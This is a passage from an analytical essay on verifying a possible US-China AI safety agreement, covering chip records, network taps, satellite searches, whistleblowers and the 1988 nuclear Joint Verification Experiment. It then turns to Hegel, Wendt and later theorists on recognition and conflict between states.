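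One method is to measure how much work a data centre does and subtract the declared work. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Inspectors with power meters could only roughly estimate how many of those hours the declared work accounts for, because chips running different jobs use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their capacity. With an error of 10%, a laboratory could hide 720,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running all month. Inspectors could still detect a large secret training run, but they could miss many secret safety tests. Baker and colleagues limit most of their analysis to work that takes thousands of chips several months, and a safety test can be far smaller.

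Chips that keep their own records could do better. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which model it ran on which data. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which the laboratory could neither delete a certificate nor avoid creating one. For instance, the chip could number its certificates with a counter that only goes up, so that a missing number would reveal a deletion. This is the most direct answer to withheld results, but it depends on the security of the chip, which is also a weakness of enclaves.

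Other designs would have chips limit their own use, for example by blocking forbidden jobs or slowing down unless they received a fresh licence every few weeks. Whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's data centres, a power that neither Washington nor Beijing would willingly give the other. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement, in which each country licenses its own chips and the other can see the licences but not block them.

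In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how two hostile blocs could come to trust such hardware. They consider a separate "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The blocs could review an existing design together or develop a new one, justifying each choice to the other side's engineers. If the blocs didn't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed, so a secret flaw in one would not be enough to compromise the system. Both blocs would still have to trust the case, or put one bloc's case inside the other's.

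Aarne and Petrie also propose examining a random sample of finished devices in great detail. If inspectors sampled one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device if 1,000 had been tampered with. An attacker who needed to tamper with only a few devices would probably escape detection.

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, rather than the chips inside it, so that neither side would need to trust the other's processors. A device would fingerprint all the data that goes in or out and send the other government only the fingerprints. That government could later pick some at random and require the laboratory to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, would let the laboratory see everything the device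 sent abroad and confirm that it contained only fingerprints.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but in June 2026 it was still a design. It would work only if guards made sure that the data centre had no other connection. Its main unsolved weakness is that information could leave hidden in a model's ordinary answers. The device is meant to stop large amounts of data from leaving unnoticed, so it would do little to keep a withheld safety result secret, since an employee could reveal the result with the word "failed".

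### Finding undeclared models

Governments could start with physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread one training run over many sites.

A chip's response time could also help to prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The method locates only chips that reply, and the response time proves nothing if someone has extracted a chip's secret key, since another machine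 could then answer in its place.

Large secret sites are hard to hide from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that, if nobody tried to conceal them, observers could find most data centres with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips, however, can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

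The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner through public sources. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

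Even a perfect search for large sites could miss prohibited uses of a model, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on what people use models for would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant group of chips. A state could train a model openly for a permitted purpose, then copy it to a small hidden site and use it there for something else.

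Witnesses to a violation may be easier to find than a small building. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have noticed a serious violation. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie, and arranging regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. Payments and anonymity could encourage employees to speak. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other government's consent.

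Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a determined state. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret model might face an espionage charge, even if the agreement protected witnesses. The government could also restrict the secret to a few loyal people, and AI that automates research will reduce the number it needs. An intelligence agency may be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing the source, so the accused state can deny the violation.

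### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six "layers" and treat satellite images, cameras and financial audits as supplements. Each layer could in principle check all the relevant claims by itself, so if one fails, another may still work.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Rivals may not trust the chip maker, and flaws in hardware are hard to repair | Companies sell enclaves, but nobody has shown that they can resist a hostile state |
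| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips | The most thorough versions require redesigned hardware | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors, with rechecking | Measured work does not match declared work | Small violations fit within the margin of error | Needs better analysis and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Secrecy, loyalty and fear | Could start soon |
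| Interviews | Employees contradict the declaration or one another | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence for themselves | Evidence is hard to share, and the work is hostile | In use |

Multiple layers of verification help most when they fail independently. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But a state that controls the chip factory, the data centre and the police can attack several layers at once, so the true figure would be lower. Tampering with chips takes people, though, and some of them might reveal it.

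Scher and Thiergart similarly found in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace immature technology. For example, inspectors can count chips in person if they cannot verify the chips' location electronically, and a government that does not trust a secure enclave can guard a room instead. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to a known data centre if inspectors cannot verify its work, then continuing to check that the power stays off.

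The 2026 papers suggest that this is still roughly right. A laboratory could already fingerprint its weights, and the two governments could agree on visits and build a guarded test room without inventing a new chip. These steps would help considerably in checking a declared model and a declared test, but withheld results and small hidden sites would still mostly go undetected. The shortcut also requires the governments to open their best data centres to each other, which is the access they least want to give.

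### When no amount of monitoring will do

Political scientists studying weapons have described the same problem. Rivals would save money by agreeing to limit arms races, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to the need for monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that its security suffers. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, which would help an attacker. An extension in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix gives the same main results when both states can arm, not just one.

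Sometimes no level of monitoring satisfies both sides. Suppose Washington will sign only if it has at least a 90% chance of exposing a violation, and Beijing will sign only if the chance of a damaging leak is at most 5%. These figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of exposing a violation | Chance of a damaging leak |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and chip counts | 40% | 1% |
| A week of inspections inside the data centre | 75% | 8% |
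| Inspections with access to code and logs | 95% | 25% |
| Sealed test room and random rechecking | 90% | 4% |

With only the first three arrangements available, the two governments cannot agree, even if both intend to comply. The sealed room makes a deal possible because it reveals less for the same amount of checking. Technical research on verification is valuable mostly for this reason.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new tools such as small satellites and AI can make an agreement harder to reach if they help espionage more than they help monitoring. An AI system that could search a laboratory's logs for violations could also search them for trade secrets. Even a test result can be sensitive. If an American model fails a test for dangerous hacking ability and Beijing sees the result, it learns that the United States has a powerful cyber weapon.

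Technologies with both civilian and military uses make the trade-off worse. States want to restrict the military uses without giving up the civilian ones, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two uses look alike, and this exposes much more than the agreement covers if the same places serve both. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, so inspecting them reveals little else. But an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships sees everything else under construction there.

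The same AI model can repair software or attack it, and the same data centre can serve banks, hospitals and an army. To confirm that a model was not planning military operations, an inspector would have to read what its users asked, which no defence ministry would allow. The human-control agreement that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 is therefore especially hard to verify. A commitment to test every large model before release is easier to verify because it applies whatever the model is for, so inspectors do not need to distinguish military from civilian use.

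### The 1988 nuclear experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union found an acceptable level of access in one narrow case. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the limit. Several American presidents maintained that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not reliably show whether a test exceeded it.

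The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which estimates the size of a blast from how quickly the shock wave crushes and shortens an electrical cable buried near the bomb. The Soviets preferred to measure the tremor in the earth. The American method was more intrusive. Its cable had to lie within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion, whereas the Soviet instruments could be many miles away (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Washington considered CORRTEX more accurate. *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the two foreign ministers had agreed in September 1987 on an experiment in principle, but not on the method.

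They settled the matter by trying both in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country exploded one device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site while scientists from the other measured it. The Nevada test was on 17 August 1988, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), and the test at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan followed on 14 September. Both teams had their own instruments at both sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

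The two countries gave each other remarkable access while still aiming missiles at each other. American military aircraft flew deep into Soviet territory, and a photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows airmen tying down 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the journey. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own rig and drill the hole at Semipalatinsk. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American official said that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring.

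Afterwards, the White House said in a September statement, held in the Reagan Library, that CORRTEX had proved effective and "nonintrusive" and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use. The US government had wanted CORRTEX all along, so the better evidence is that the two countries later agreed on a verification protocol and the treaty came into force in 1990. A participant quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credited the step-by-step work with building trust between the teams.

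The case fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. The cable gave the Americans the number they needed, and an explosion staged for visitors put few weapon secrets at risk. It also fits the argument about dual use, because an inspector at a remote nuclear test site would see little civilian activity. The experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring caused the agreement, because relations were already improving and leaders who wanted the treaty had a reason to let the experiment succeed.

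Scher and Thiergart's point about access holds here too, since the two governments overcame a dispute about remote sensing by letting each other in. But several things that helped in 1988 are missing in AI:

- **The measurement.** Both sides accepted the kiloton as a unit. They have no such unit for how much a model helps someone make a pathogen.
- **The secret.** A reading of a bomb's yield is not a bomb, but a copy of a model's weights is the model.
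- **Hidden tests.** A large undeclared explosion shakes the ground in other countries. An undeclared model gives no such signal.
- **Later changes.** Nobody can alter an explosion after measuring it, whereas a developer can retrain a model the day after its test.
- **The stakes.** Each superpower could already destroy the other, and a limit on test size did not change that. An article in War on the Rocks notes that some arms control rested on such parity, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

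The treaty also took 16 years from signature to entry into force. Bombs changed slowly enough that the same cable stayed useful throughout, but a method for checking AI chips or models could become obsolete within a few years.

Washington and Beijing could still run an AI equivalent of a nuclear explosion set off only to test the measuring instruments. Each could train a small model of no military or commercial value, falsify a few segments of the training log, and invite the other to bring its own computers and look for the false segments. Both would learn whether sealed rooms and random rechecking work against a skilled opponent, and neither would have to reveal a real secret. Neither would learn anything about models the other had not declared.

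## Hegel on recognition between states that have no judge above them

Inspections can show whether a rival's laboratory reported accurately, but they cannot make two governments treat each other as equals or settle who is right when the two read the same evidence differently. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) wrote about both problems. In a passage about a lord and a bondsman, he argued that recognition won by force is worth little to the winner. In his later political philosophy, he described independent states that want recognition from one another and have no court above them.

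### The lord and the bondsman

The passage comes from Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) and concerns two individuals, not two states. Hegel's prose is notoriously hard, but the argument breaks down into seven steps:

1. Someone who thinks of himself as free and independent has only his own word for it. To be certain, he needs another to acknowledge it.
2. Only another self-conscious being can do that. The things he uses and consumes cannot.
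3. At first each of the two wants acknowledgement without giving any, because each sees the other as a mere object in his way.
4. Each tries to prove that he values his independence more than his life, so they fight to the death.
5. If one kills the other, he has gained nothing, because a dead man acknowledges nobody.
6. If one gives in to save his life, he becomes the bondsman. He acknowledges the lord and works for him, and the lord does not acknowledge him in return.
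7. The lord wanted an independent person to confirm his standing, but he has made the only available witness dependent on him. He therefore lacks what he fought for.

Hegel calls the result "one-sided and unequal" recognition. Real recognition needs two parties who each do for the other what they ask for themselves.

In Hegel's argument, an acknowledgement is worth having only if it depends on whether it is deserved. The bondsman is forced to praise the lord and would do so whether or not the lord deserved it, so his praise carries no information. A clean report from a laboratory that calls every model clean is uninformative for the same reason.

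Hegel's point is that the lord lacks confirmation whether or not he notices, so the fact that many rulers have been content with flattery is not much of an objection. Hegel also grants that the lord benefits from domination, because he enjoys the product of the bondsman's work, but he does not gain recognition.

Hegel thinks the bondsman unexpectedly acquires a "mind of his own", while the lord only consumes. The fear of death has shaken everything the bondsman took for granted, and he then shapes lasting things through his work, in which he can see his own ability. Hegel may be right about how the bondsman sees himself, but the bondsman still has a master.

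If a dominant power used sanctions to make a weaker state accept its safety certificates and praise its leadership, the forced acceptance would still be useful, because the dominant power's exporters would save the cost of a second test. The praise would be nearly worthless, and the weaker state would probably withdraw it as soon as it could. Hegel's argument is therefore a stronger objection to forced recognition of status than to forced recognition of tests. But the dominant power would also lose a check on its own testing, because a foreign laboratory that must approve every result can no longer catch mistakes.

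Hegel himself limited where the passage applies. Jaeschke (2018), in *Anerkennung als Prinzip staatlicher und zwischenstaatlicher Ordnung*, quotes lectures from 1823 in which Hegel said that the struggle for recognition belongs to the state of nature, the condition of people without common laws. The struggle makes no sense among citizens, whose laws already treat each of them as a person. States have no such laws above them, and Jaeschke thinks a reader can apply the passage to them by putting the word "state" in front of "self-consciousness". This is a little hasty, because a state is not a single mind that fears death. But Hegel did describe some wars between peoples as struggles for recognition.

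### Independence, treaties and war

Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) starts from the claim that people are free only within a working state, whose laws and institutions let them pursue their own ends as members of a whole. Such a state is an individual, and therefore separate from other states. Hegel calls independence a people's most basic freedom and its "highest dignity", and thinks that anyone who expects a nation to give it up willingly does not understand nations. He therefore did not consider a world state formed by consent a serious possibility.

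He also thought that war had an ethical side, because it reminds citizens that their lives and property are not the highest good. He compared it to the winds that keep the sea from going foul, and warned that a long peace corrupts nations. Sweden seems to be a counterexample, since it has not gone to war with another state since 1814 and shows no obvious sign of such corruption. His account of treaties does not depend on this view of war.

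Hegel argues that international law remains an "ought". Its basic rule is that states should keep their treaties, but in practice, Hegel says, they sometimes do and sometimes don't. Inside a state, a court decides what is right and has the power to enforce its decision. Nobody has that power over states. They stay above the agreements they make, because each agreement rests on the will of the states that made it. *German Idealism after Kant* (2023) notes that a philosophy that derives all law from the state seemed unable to provide a basis for binding law between states.

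"There is no Praetor to judge between states", Hegel writes, referring to the Roman magistrate in charge of the courts. An arbitrator can help, but only if both sides accept him. Immanuel Kant had proposed a league of states to settle every dispute peacefully. Hegel replied that the league would depend on its members' continuing agreement, which is missing when they quarrel. He added that a league would itself become an individual and have to create an enemy. The first reply is strong, but the second is not, because the outsiders a league needs don't have to be enemies. Switzerland, for example, is outside the European Union and at peace with it.

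Giladi, in *Hegel on International Recognition*, distinguishes arbitration from adjudication. States can set up a tribunal, but its ruling is only a recommendation if the losing state is unwilling to obey and strong enough to resist. Giladi also cites an example from Hegel's early essay on the German constitution, in which state A complains that state B has violated one of A's rights, and B answers that it was exercising a right of its own. Both may be correct, because the rights conflict and nobody can rank them.

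Giladi concludes that a state that claims a right is expressing an interest in legal language. This goes too far where a treaty sets a clear limit. If two states agree to keep their nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, a complaint about a 200-kiloton test is also a factual claim. On Hegel's account, states can set a common standard by treaty, but no treaty gives them a judge with power over them or a way to enforce a ruling.

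If states disagree and neither gives way, Hegel says, only war can settle the matter. He gives three reasons to expect trouble:

- **Honour.** No rule determines which injuries count as a breach of treaty or an insult. A state may decide that its honour is at stake in something minute.
- **Fear.** A state does not wait for an injury to happen. The thought of a coming danger is enough to cause a conflict, and governments estimate that danger by guessing at each other's intentions.
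- **Self-interest.** The highest law for a state is its own welfare, not the good of humanity.

Fear is the one that better evidence can reduce, since inspections replace some of the guessing. They do much less about honour.

Disputes between states with no judge above them do not always lead to war, though. No judge could end the transatlantic dispute over hormone-treated beef, but it led to tariffs rather than war. Giladi allows that Hegel might not have ruled out a world in which trade wars replaced real ones. States can also keep an agreement out of self-interest for as long as it serves both sides.

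Hegel thought that recognition limits war even after it has begun. States at war still recognise one another as states, so they must leave peace possible, spare envoys, and not attack families or private life. He attributed this restraint mainly to custom, and thought that European peoples behaved better towards each other because their laws and civilisation had a common basis. These shared customs gave little protection in the European wars of the twentieth century.

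The only judge Hegel places above states is world history. He denies that its verdict is just the victory of the strongest, since he sees history as the growth of reason and freedom. But the verdict comes only after the event, and no losing state can appeal. He also holds that one nation leads in each age and that the others have no rights against it. This makes world history useless for settling a dispute between living governments, and the leading nation could easily use it as an excuse.

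### Free states and national honour

Readers who hope that the spread of free institutions will bring peace get little support from Hegel. He thought that a state with a strong individuality takes offence more easily after a long peace at home, because it looks for something to do abroad. Lee (2017), in *Freedom, the state, and war*, builds a larger argument on that remark:

1. Freedom is real only within particular institutions, and those institutions have borders.
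2. When they work well, citizens come to see the state's interests as their own.
3. Such citizens are willing to make sacrifices for the state, which makes it more united.
4. A more united state separates itself more sharply from others and guards its honour more closely.

Two free states could therefore quarrel more bitterly than two divided ones. Lee uses this to argue against the idea that states with similar constitutions will gradually come to resemble one another and live in peace. Hegel's own example, from a lecture, was that the English people had often pressed for war and to some extent forced ministers to wage it, and only later decided that the war had been useless.

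The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Citizens may be willing to die defending their country without wanting to provoke another. Hegel's remark is about long domestic peace, which a repressive state can also have. Lee argues from Hegel's text rather than from the history of wars, in which democracies have seldom fought each other. That history is evidence against the strong version of the claim.

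A weaker version is believable, namely that freedom at home does not by itself make a government easier to deal with. Voters who would punish their leaders for breaking a promise make that promise more credible, but they may also punish them for making a concession to a rival if they see it as an insult.

### Whether recognition is necessary

Hegel's main statement on recognition is in §331 of the *Philosophy of Right*. He says that every state is entitled to have its neighbours recognise it as sovereign, but that this entitlement is "purely formal". Recognition depends on the neighbours' own judgement and will, and they may first consider the state's constitution and general condition.

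Scholars disagree about whether this makes recognition necessary. Andrew Buchwalter argues that for Hegel a community must recognise other communities and be recognised by them. Robert Williams similarly treats recognition as a condition of a state's legitimacy and full statehood. Giladi denies that recognition is necessary. Inside a state, legislation, education and enforcement guarantee that people recognise each other as persons. Nothing guarantees recognition between states, so it depends on arbitrary will and is possible but never necessary.

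Hegel said in a lecture that a state "must" have recognition, disagreeing with Napoleon's boast that the French Republic needed recognition no more than the sun did. Giladi reads this "must" like the one in "I must have coffee". The Republic would benefit from recognition and ought to seek it, but it had existed for years while European monarchies refused it.

Hegel's remark to §331 is the best test of the two readings. He begins by saying that a state without relations to other states is no more a real individual than a human being without dealings with other people is a real person. Williams takes this to mean that a state needs recognition. Giladi answers that Hegel refers the reader there to §322, which describes states as independent of one another and does not mention recognition. Hegel then says that a state's authority is partly a purely domestic matter, but that it is "no less essential"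 that other states give this authority its "full and final legitimation". Giladi quotes the first point in support and, in a footnote, treats the second as only an addition to a legitimacy that is fundamentally internal. But Hegel puts the two points on the same level, so Buchwalter and Williams are more convincing here.

Giladi is right that no state can count on recognition, since §331 leaves its neighbours to decide whether to recognise it. But the same remark requires a state that wants recognition to grant it in return. Buchwalter's claim that a state must recognise others therefore holds only for states that want to be recognised.

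The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because something can be necessary without being guaranteed. For example, a patient may need a kidney that nobody is obliged to give. Giladi disagrees, arguing that for Hegel, whatever the full development of "spirit" requires is bound to happen, so if recognition might not happen, it cannot be required. That may hold for history as a whole, and Giladi accepts that Hegel expected recognition to spread as a general rule. But it does not follow that each state must be recognized at every moment.

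The lecture about Napoleon supports a middle position, that a state can exist without recognition but cannot have full dealings with its neighbours. Hegel says there that more is at issue than the state's existence, and adds that states enter into many kinds of relations and must first recognise each other to do so.

Relations between the United States and the People's Republic of China are a fair test of that. Washington did not recognise the People's Republic until 1979, thirty years after its foundation, though the Chinese state plainly existed all that time. The two governments held regular talks between ambassadors from 1955, which is more than Hegel's remark would suggest, but they had no embassies or trade agreement until 1979. Rivals can start with limited dealings like these talks before they recognise each other.

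Empires can also abuse Hegel's rule. If neighbours may judge a state's institutions before they recognise it, a powerful state can refuse standing to any people it considers backward. Hegel accepted this, writing that "civilised" nations may treat the independence of "barbarians" as a mere formality.

### Do states need recognition at all?

A child becomes a person with rights and a sense of self by growing up among other people. A state may not need other states in the same way. Hegel says states differ from persons because they mostly meet their own needs within their borders. Lee uses this difference to argue against the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who extends the struggle for recognition from persons to states and expects it to end in a world state. Giladi also thinks states and persons are not comparable in this respect.

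Lee's objection is hard to reconcile with Lee's other argument, that free states become more sensitive about their honour and standing. The two are consistent only if states want recognition but don't need it to be states. That is probably right, and wanting recognition is enough to cause conflict, since governments fight over many things they don't need.

Self-sufficiency was also more plausible in 1821 than it is now. A state can grow its own grain and run its own courts, but it cannot protect its people from a pathogen designed abroad by acting only at home. It has to deal with the other state, which requires at least some recognition.

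Jaeschke thinks the issue has become marginal. Modern international law does not make statehood depend on recognition, because new states enter a common legal order that already exists. He concludes that the community of nations has left the struggle for recognition behind, as citizens did long ago. This looks too optimistic. Critical Legal Thinking's *One's own morality as the highest court* (2026) returns to Hegel because of President Trump's statement that he does not need international law and that only "his own morality, his own mind" constrains him. That statement describes the world of §330, where law between states is an "ought". Jaeschke is right about formal statehood, which neither Washington nor Beijing now denies the other, but they do dispute equal standing, which the legal order does not settle.

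In the remark to §331, Hegel says that one state should not meddle in another's domestic affairs, but also that states which recognise each other cannot be indifferent to those affairs. Each has to know whether the other really respects its independence. Hegel gives neither state a right to inspect the other's affairs, and this gap matters for any agreement that needs checking.

According to Jaeschke, Hegel's older contemporary Johann Gottlieb Fichte held that states recognise each other through a treaty to protect one another's citizens, and that each may supervise the other to make sure it keeps the treaty. Fichte also thought that a refusal of recognition was a valid ground for war. Jaeschke prefers Hegel's restraint, because states that attach moral conditions to recognition can invent reasons to intervene whenever they like.

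The danger is real, but a right to inspect need not come from recognition. Two states can create one by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they let each other's scientists measure nuclear explosions in 1988. On Hegel's account, such a right is only as secure as any other treaty right, and the host can refuse inspectors entry whenever it decides that its welfare requires it.

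## Later theories of recognition, status and conflict

Hegel said little about a state whose neighbours accept its sovereignty but not its standing. Japan was in that position in 1919. It had been on the winning side in the First World War and was about to take a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations. At the Paris peace conference, its delegates asked the League's founders to endorse the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Eleven of the 17 votes on the drafting commission were in favour, but President Woodrow Wilson, the chairman, ruled that the proposal had failed because the vote was not unanimous. Nobody at the conference doubted that Japan was a state, yet many Japanese took the result as an insult.

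Later scholars disagree about whether slights like this one cause conflict, and whether anything can satisfy a state that feels them.

### Several things called recognition

Part of the disagreement is about what "recognition" means. Agné, Bartelson and colleagues (2013), in *Symposium ‘The politics of international recognition’*, note that scholars use the word in separate literatures and rarely communicate across them. Bartelson (2016), in *Recognition*, distinguishes three uses. Some scholars use the word to explain how states form identities and a hierarchy by interacting with each other. Lawyers use it for the act that makes a state a legal person and an equal member of international society. Others use it for a remedy for conflict, in which political communities respect one another and so have less to fight about. Japan had legal recognition in 1919, but many Western leaders ranked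 it below the Western powers, and it was asking for something like the third kind of recognition.

*Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) makes a simpler distinction between thin and thick recognition. Thin recognition is acceptance as an independent subject with rights that a community of law should enforce. Thick recognition is respect or esteem from those whose opinion matters, which no law can compel. *Sovereign equality as misrecognition* (Zarakol 2018) similarly separates legal recognition from existential recognition, which concerns what a state takes itself to be. Status recognition can be of either kind, such as equal votes granted by treaty or another state's admiration.

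In practice the distinction is blurred, because lawyers used to make legal recognition depend partly on esteem. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage spheres, each with its own degree of recognition. In the passage, which Zarakol quotes, he put China and Japan in the barbarous sphere. Japan's 1919 proposal also combined the two kinds of recognition, because Japan sought a legal principle partly to show that it had left that sphere.

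Hostile states can still recognise each other. Bartelson cites the Italian jurist Alberico Gentili, who wrote in 1598 that war is a contest between equals and that an enemy, unlike a brigand, has a state, a treasury and citizens with whom one could make peace. Two armed rivals may therefore already recognise each other in this sense, even if neither respects the other's way of life.

### Why Wendt expects a world state

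Wendt argues that the struggle for recognition will eventually produce a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own armed forces, culture and local politics as long as they accepted binding decisions about the use of force, and the world state would not need a president. A completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify. Wendt guesses that this will take less than 100 years, but says that the argument does not depend on the timing.

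Technology is one force pushing in that direction. States that fear each other compete to build better weapons, which makes wars more destructive. Wendt borrows the political scientist Daniel Deudney's idea that this changes how large a state has to be to protect its people. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule bigger territories, and nuclear missiles have now made even those territories easy to destroy.

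Wendt does not think that fear of weapons is enough to make states accept a common authority. If each side can retaliate, both may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Trust is also a problem, because all states might be safer under a common authority, but none wants to disarm before it exists. Wendt thinks that what states want has to change, and that the desire for recognition, which he ranks alongside the desire for security, changes it.

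Wendt then needs the premise that unequal recognition cannot last. People who lack recognition accept a regime half-heartedly, so their rulers must spend more on coercion. The superior party, like Hegel's lord, also gets little satisfaction from forced respect. He admits that unequal orders have survived for long periods, because the people at the bottom put their safety first, cannot organise a revolt, or have learned to think they deserve no better. He claims only that their desire for recognition undermines such orders in the end.

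With these pieces in place, he describes five stages. Each solves a problem in the one before.

| Stage | Who recognises whom | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nobody recognises anybody, and conquest is normal | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | States accept each other's sovereignty but may still fight limited wars | Wars cost more, and citizens object to dying in them |
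| World society | States settle disputes peacefully, and foreigners' lives begin to count | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | Every member defends every other | Members can still leave, rearm or withdraw their recognition |
| World state | A common authority enforces everyone's recognition | Outside shocks might break it up for a time, but Wendt expects it to re-form |

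States can slip backwards, but Wendt thinks they would then move forward again. If Germany and Japan had conquered the world in the Second World War, for instance, he thinks their subjects would either have revolted or eventually won full recognition inside a single state.

### Where the argument is weak

The historical record on unequal recognition is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain five tons of capital ships each for every three of Japan's. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. This response fits Wendt's premise. But since 1970 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbidden its other members to have them, and nearly all of those members have stayed.

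Zarakol rejects this premise, arguing that social hierarchies are very stable because the dominant party gets a passable imitation of recognition and stigma keeps the subordinate party in its role. Wendt can reply that a surviving hierarchy has not yet had time to break down, but this is a weak defence because he could say it of any hierarchy that survives.

If two states in the first stage are equally strong, Wendt expects one of them to pull ahead and conquer the other, or both to wear themselves out and agree to recognise each other. The United States and China have recognised each other since 1979, so they belong in the second stage. He expects citizens to push states out of that stage because they do not want to die in wars that do not threaten their country's existence. But if nuclear deterrence prevents such wars, citizens have less reason to demand a new order. Wendt would answer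 that they are still at the mercy of a foreign government that keeps the right to kill them, which is true, but people have put up with this for decades.

He considers the last step the hardest and great powers the biggest obstacle to it, since they already enjoy most of the benefits of recognition without accepting any duties in return. He argues that destructive weapons will spread until small states and terrorist groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, can threaten the great powers too. Great powers would then be wise to accept a common law that satisfied everyone else. But they could instead keep the weapons out of other hands. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly an attempt to do that, and so was the American proposal in May 2026 for a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors.

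As evidence of a long trend, Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he wrote. The number of states rose during the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt also treats this rise as support for his argument, arguing that peoples must win recognition before they can freely join a larger political community. If both mergers and break-ups support the argument, no count of states could be evidence against it.

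### Shannon's objection and Wendt's reply

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that Wendt had abandoned his own school by claiming that a world state is inevitable. Constructivists hold that states' identities and interests come from how states treat each other, not from nature, so people can change them. On that view, Shannon argued, a world state is possible but not inevitable, and history may go backward as well as forward. Wendt's theory needs people to struggle for recognition, but then has impersonal forces determine where their struggles lead.

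Wendt had partly anticipated this. In the original article he compared the process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless something interrupts it, but he added that there are many routes to a world state and that people choose among them. In his reply to Shannon, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), he argued that thinking about an end point makes people more aware of how their daily actions help or hinder it. He thought it also gives them hope of reaching it and the belief that societies, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

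These may be good reasons to work towards a world state, but they do not show that one is inevitable. Shannon is right that people's choices do not matter to the outcome if they affect only the route to it, and if those choices can also prevent the outcome, it is not inevitable. States could, for example, choose to fight an all-out nuclear war, which could leave no states to unite. Dropping the word "inevitable" leaves the more modest and more believable claim that costly wars and the desire for equal standing both give states reasons to accept common rules.

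### Whether disrespect causes conflict

Wendt deals only with thin recognition, since no government can create esteem. He expects struggles over thick recognition to continue under a world state, as they do inside countries today, so a world state would not have resolved Japan's grievance. Theories of respect deal with thick recognition.

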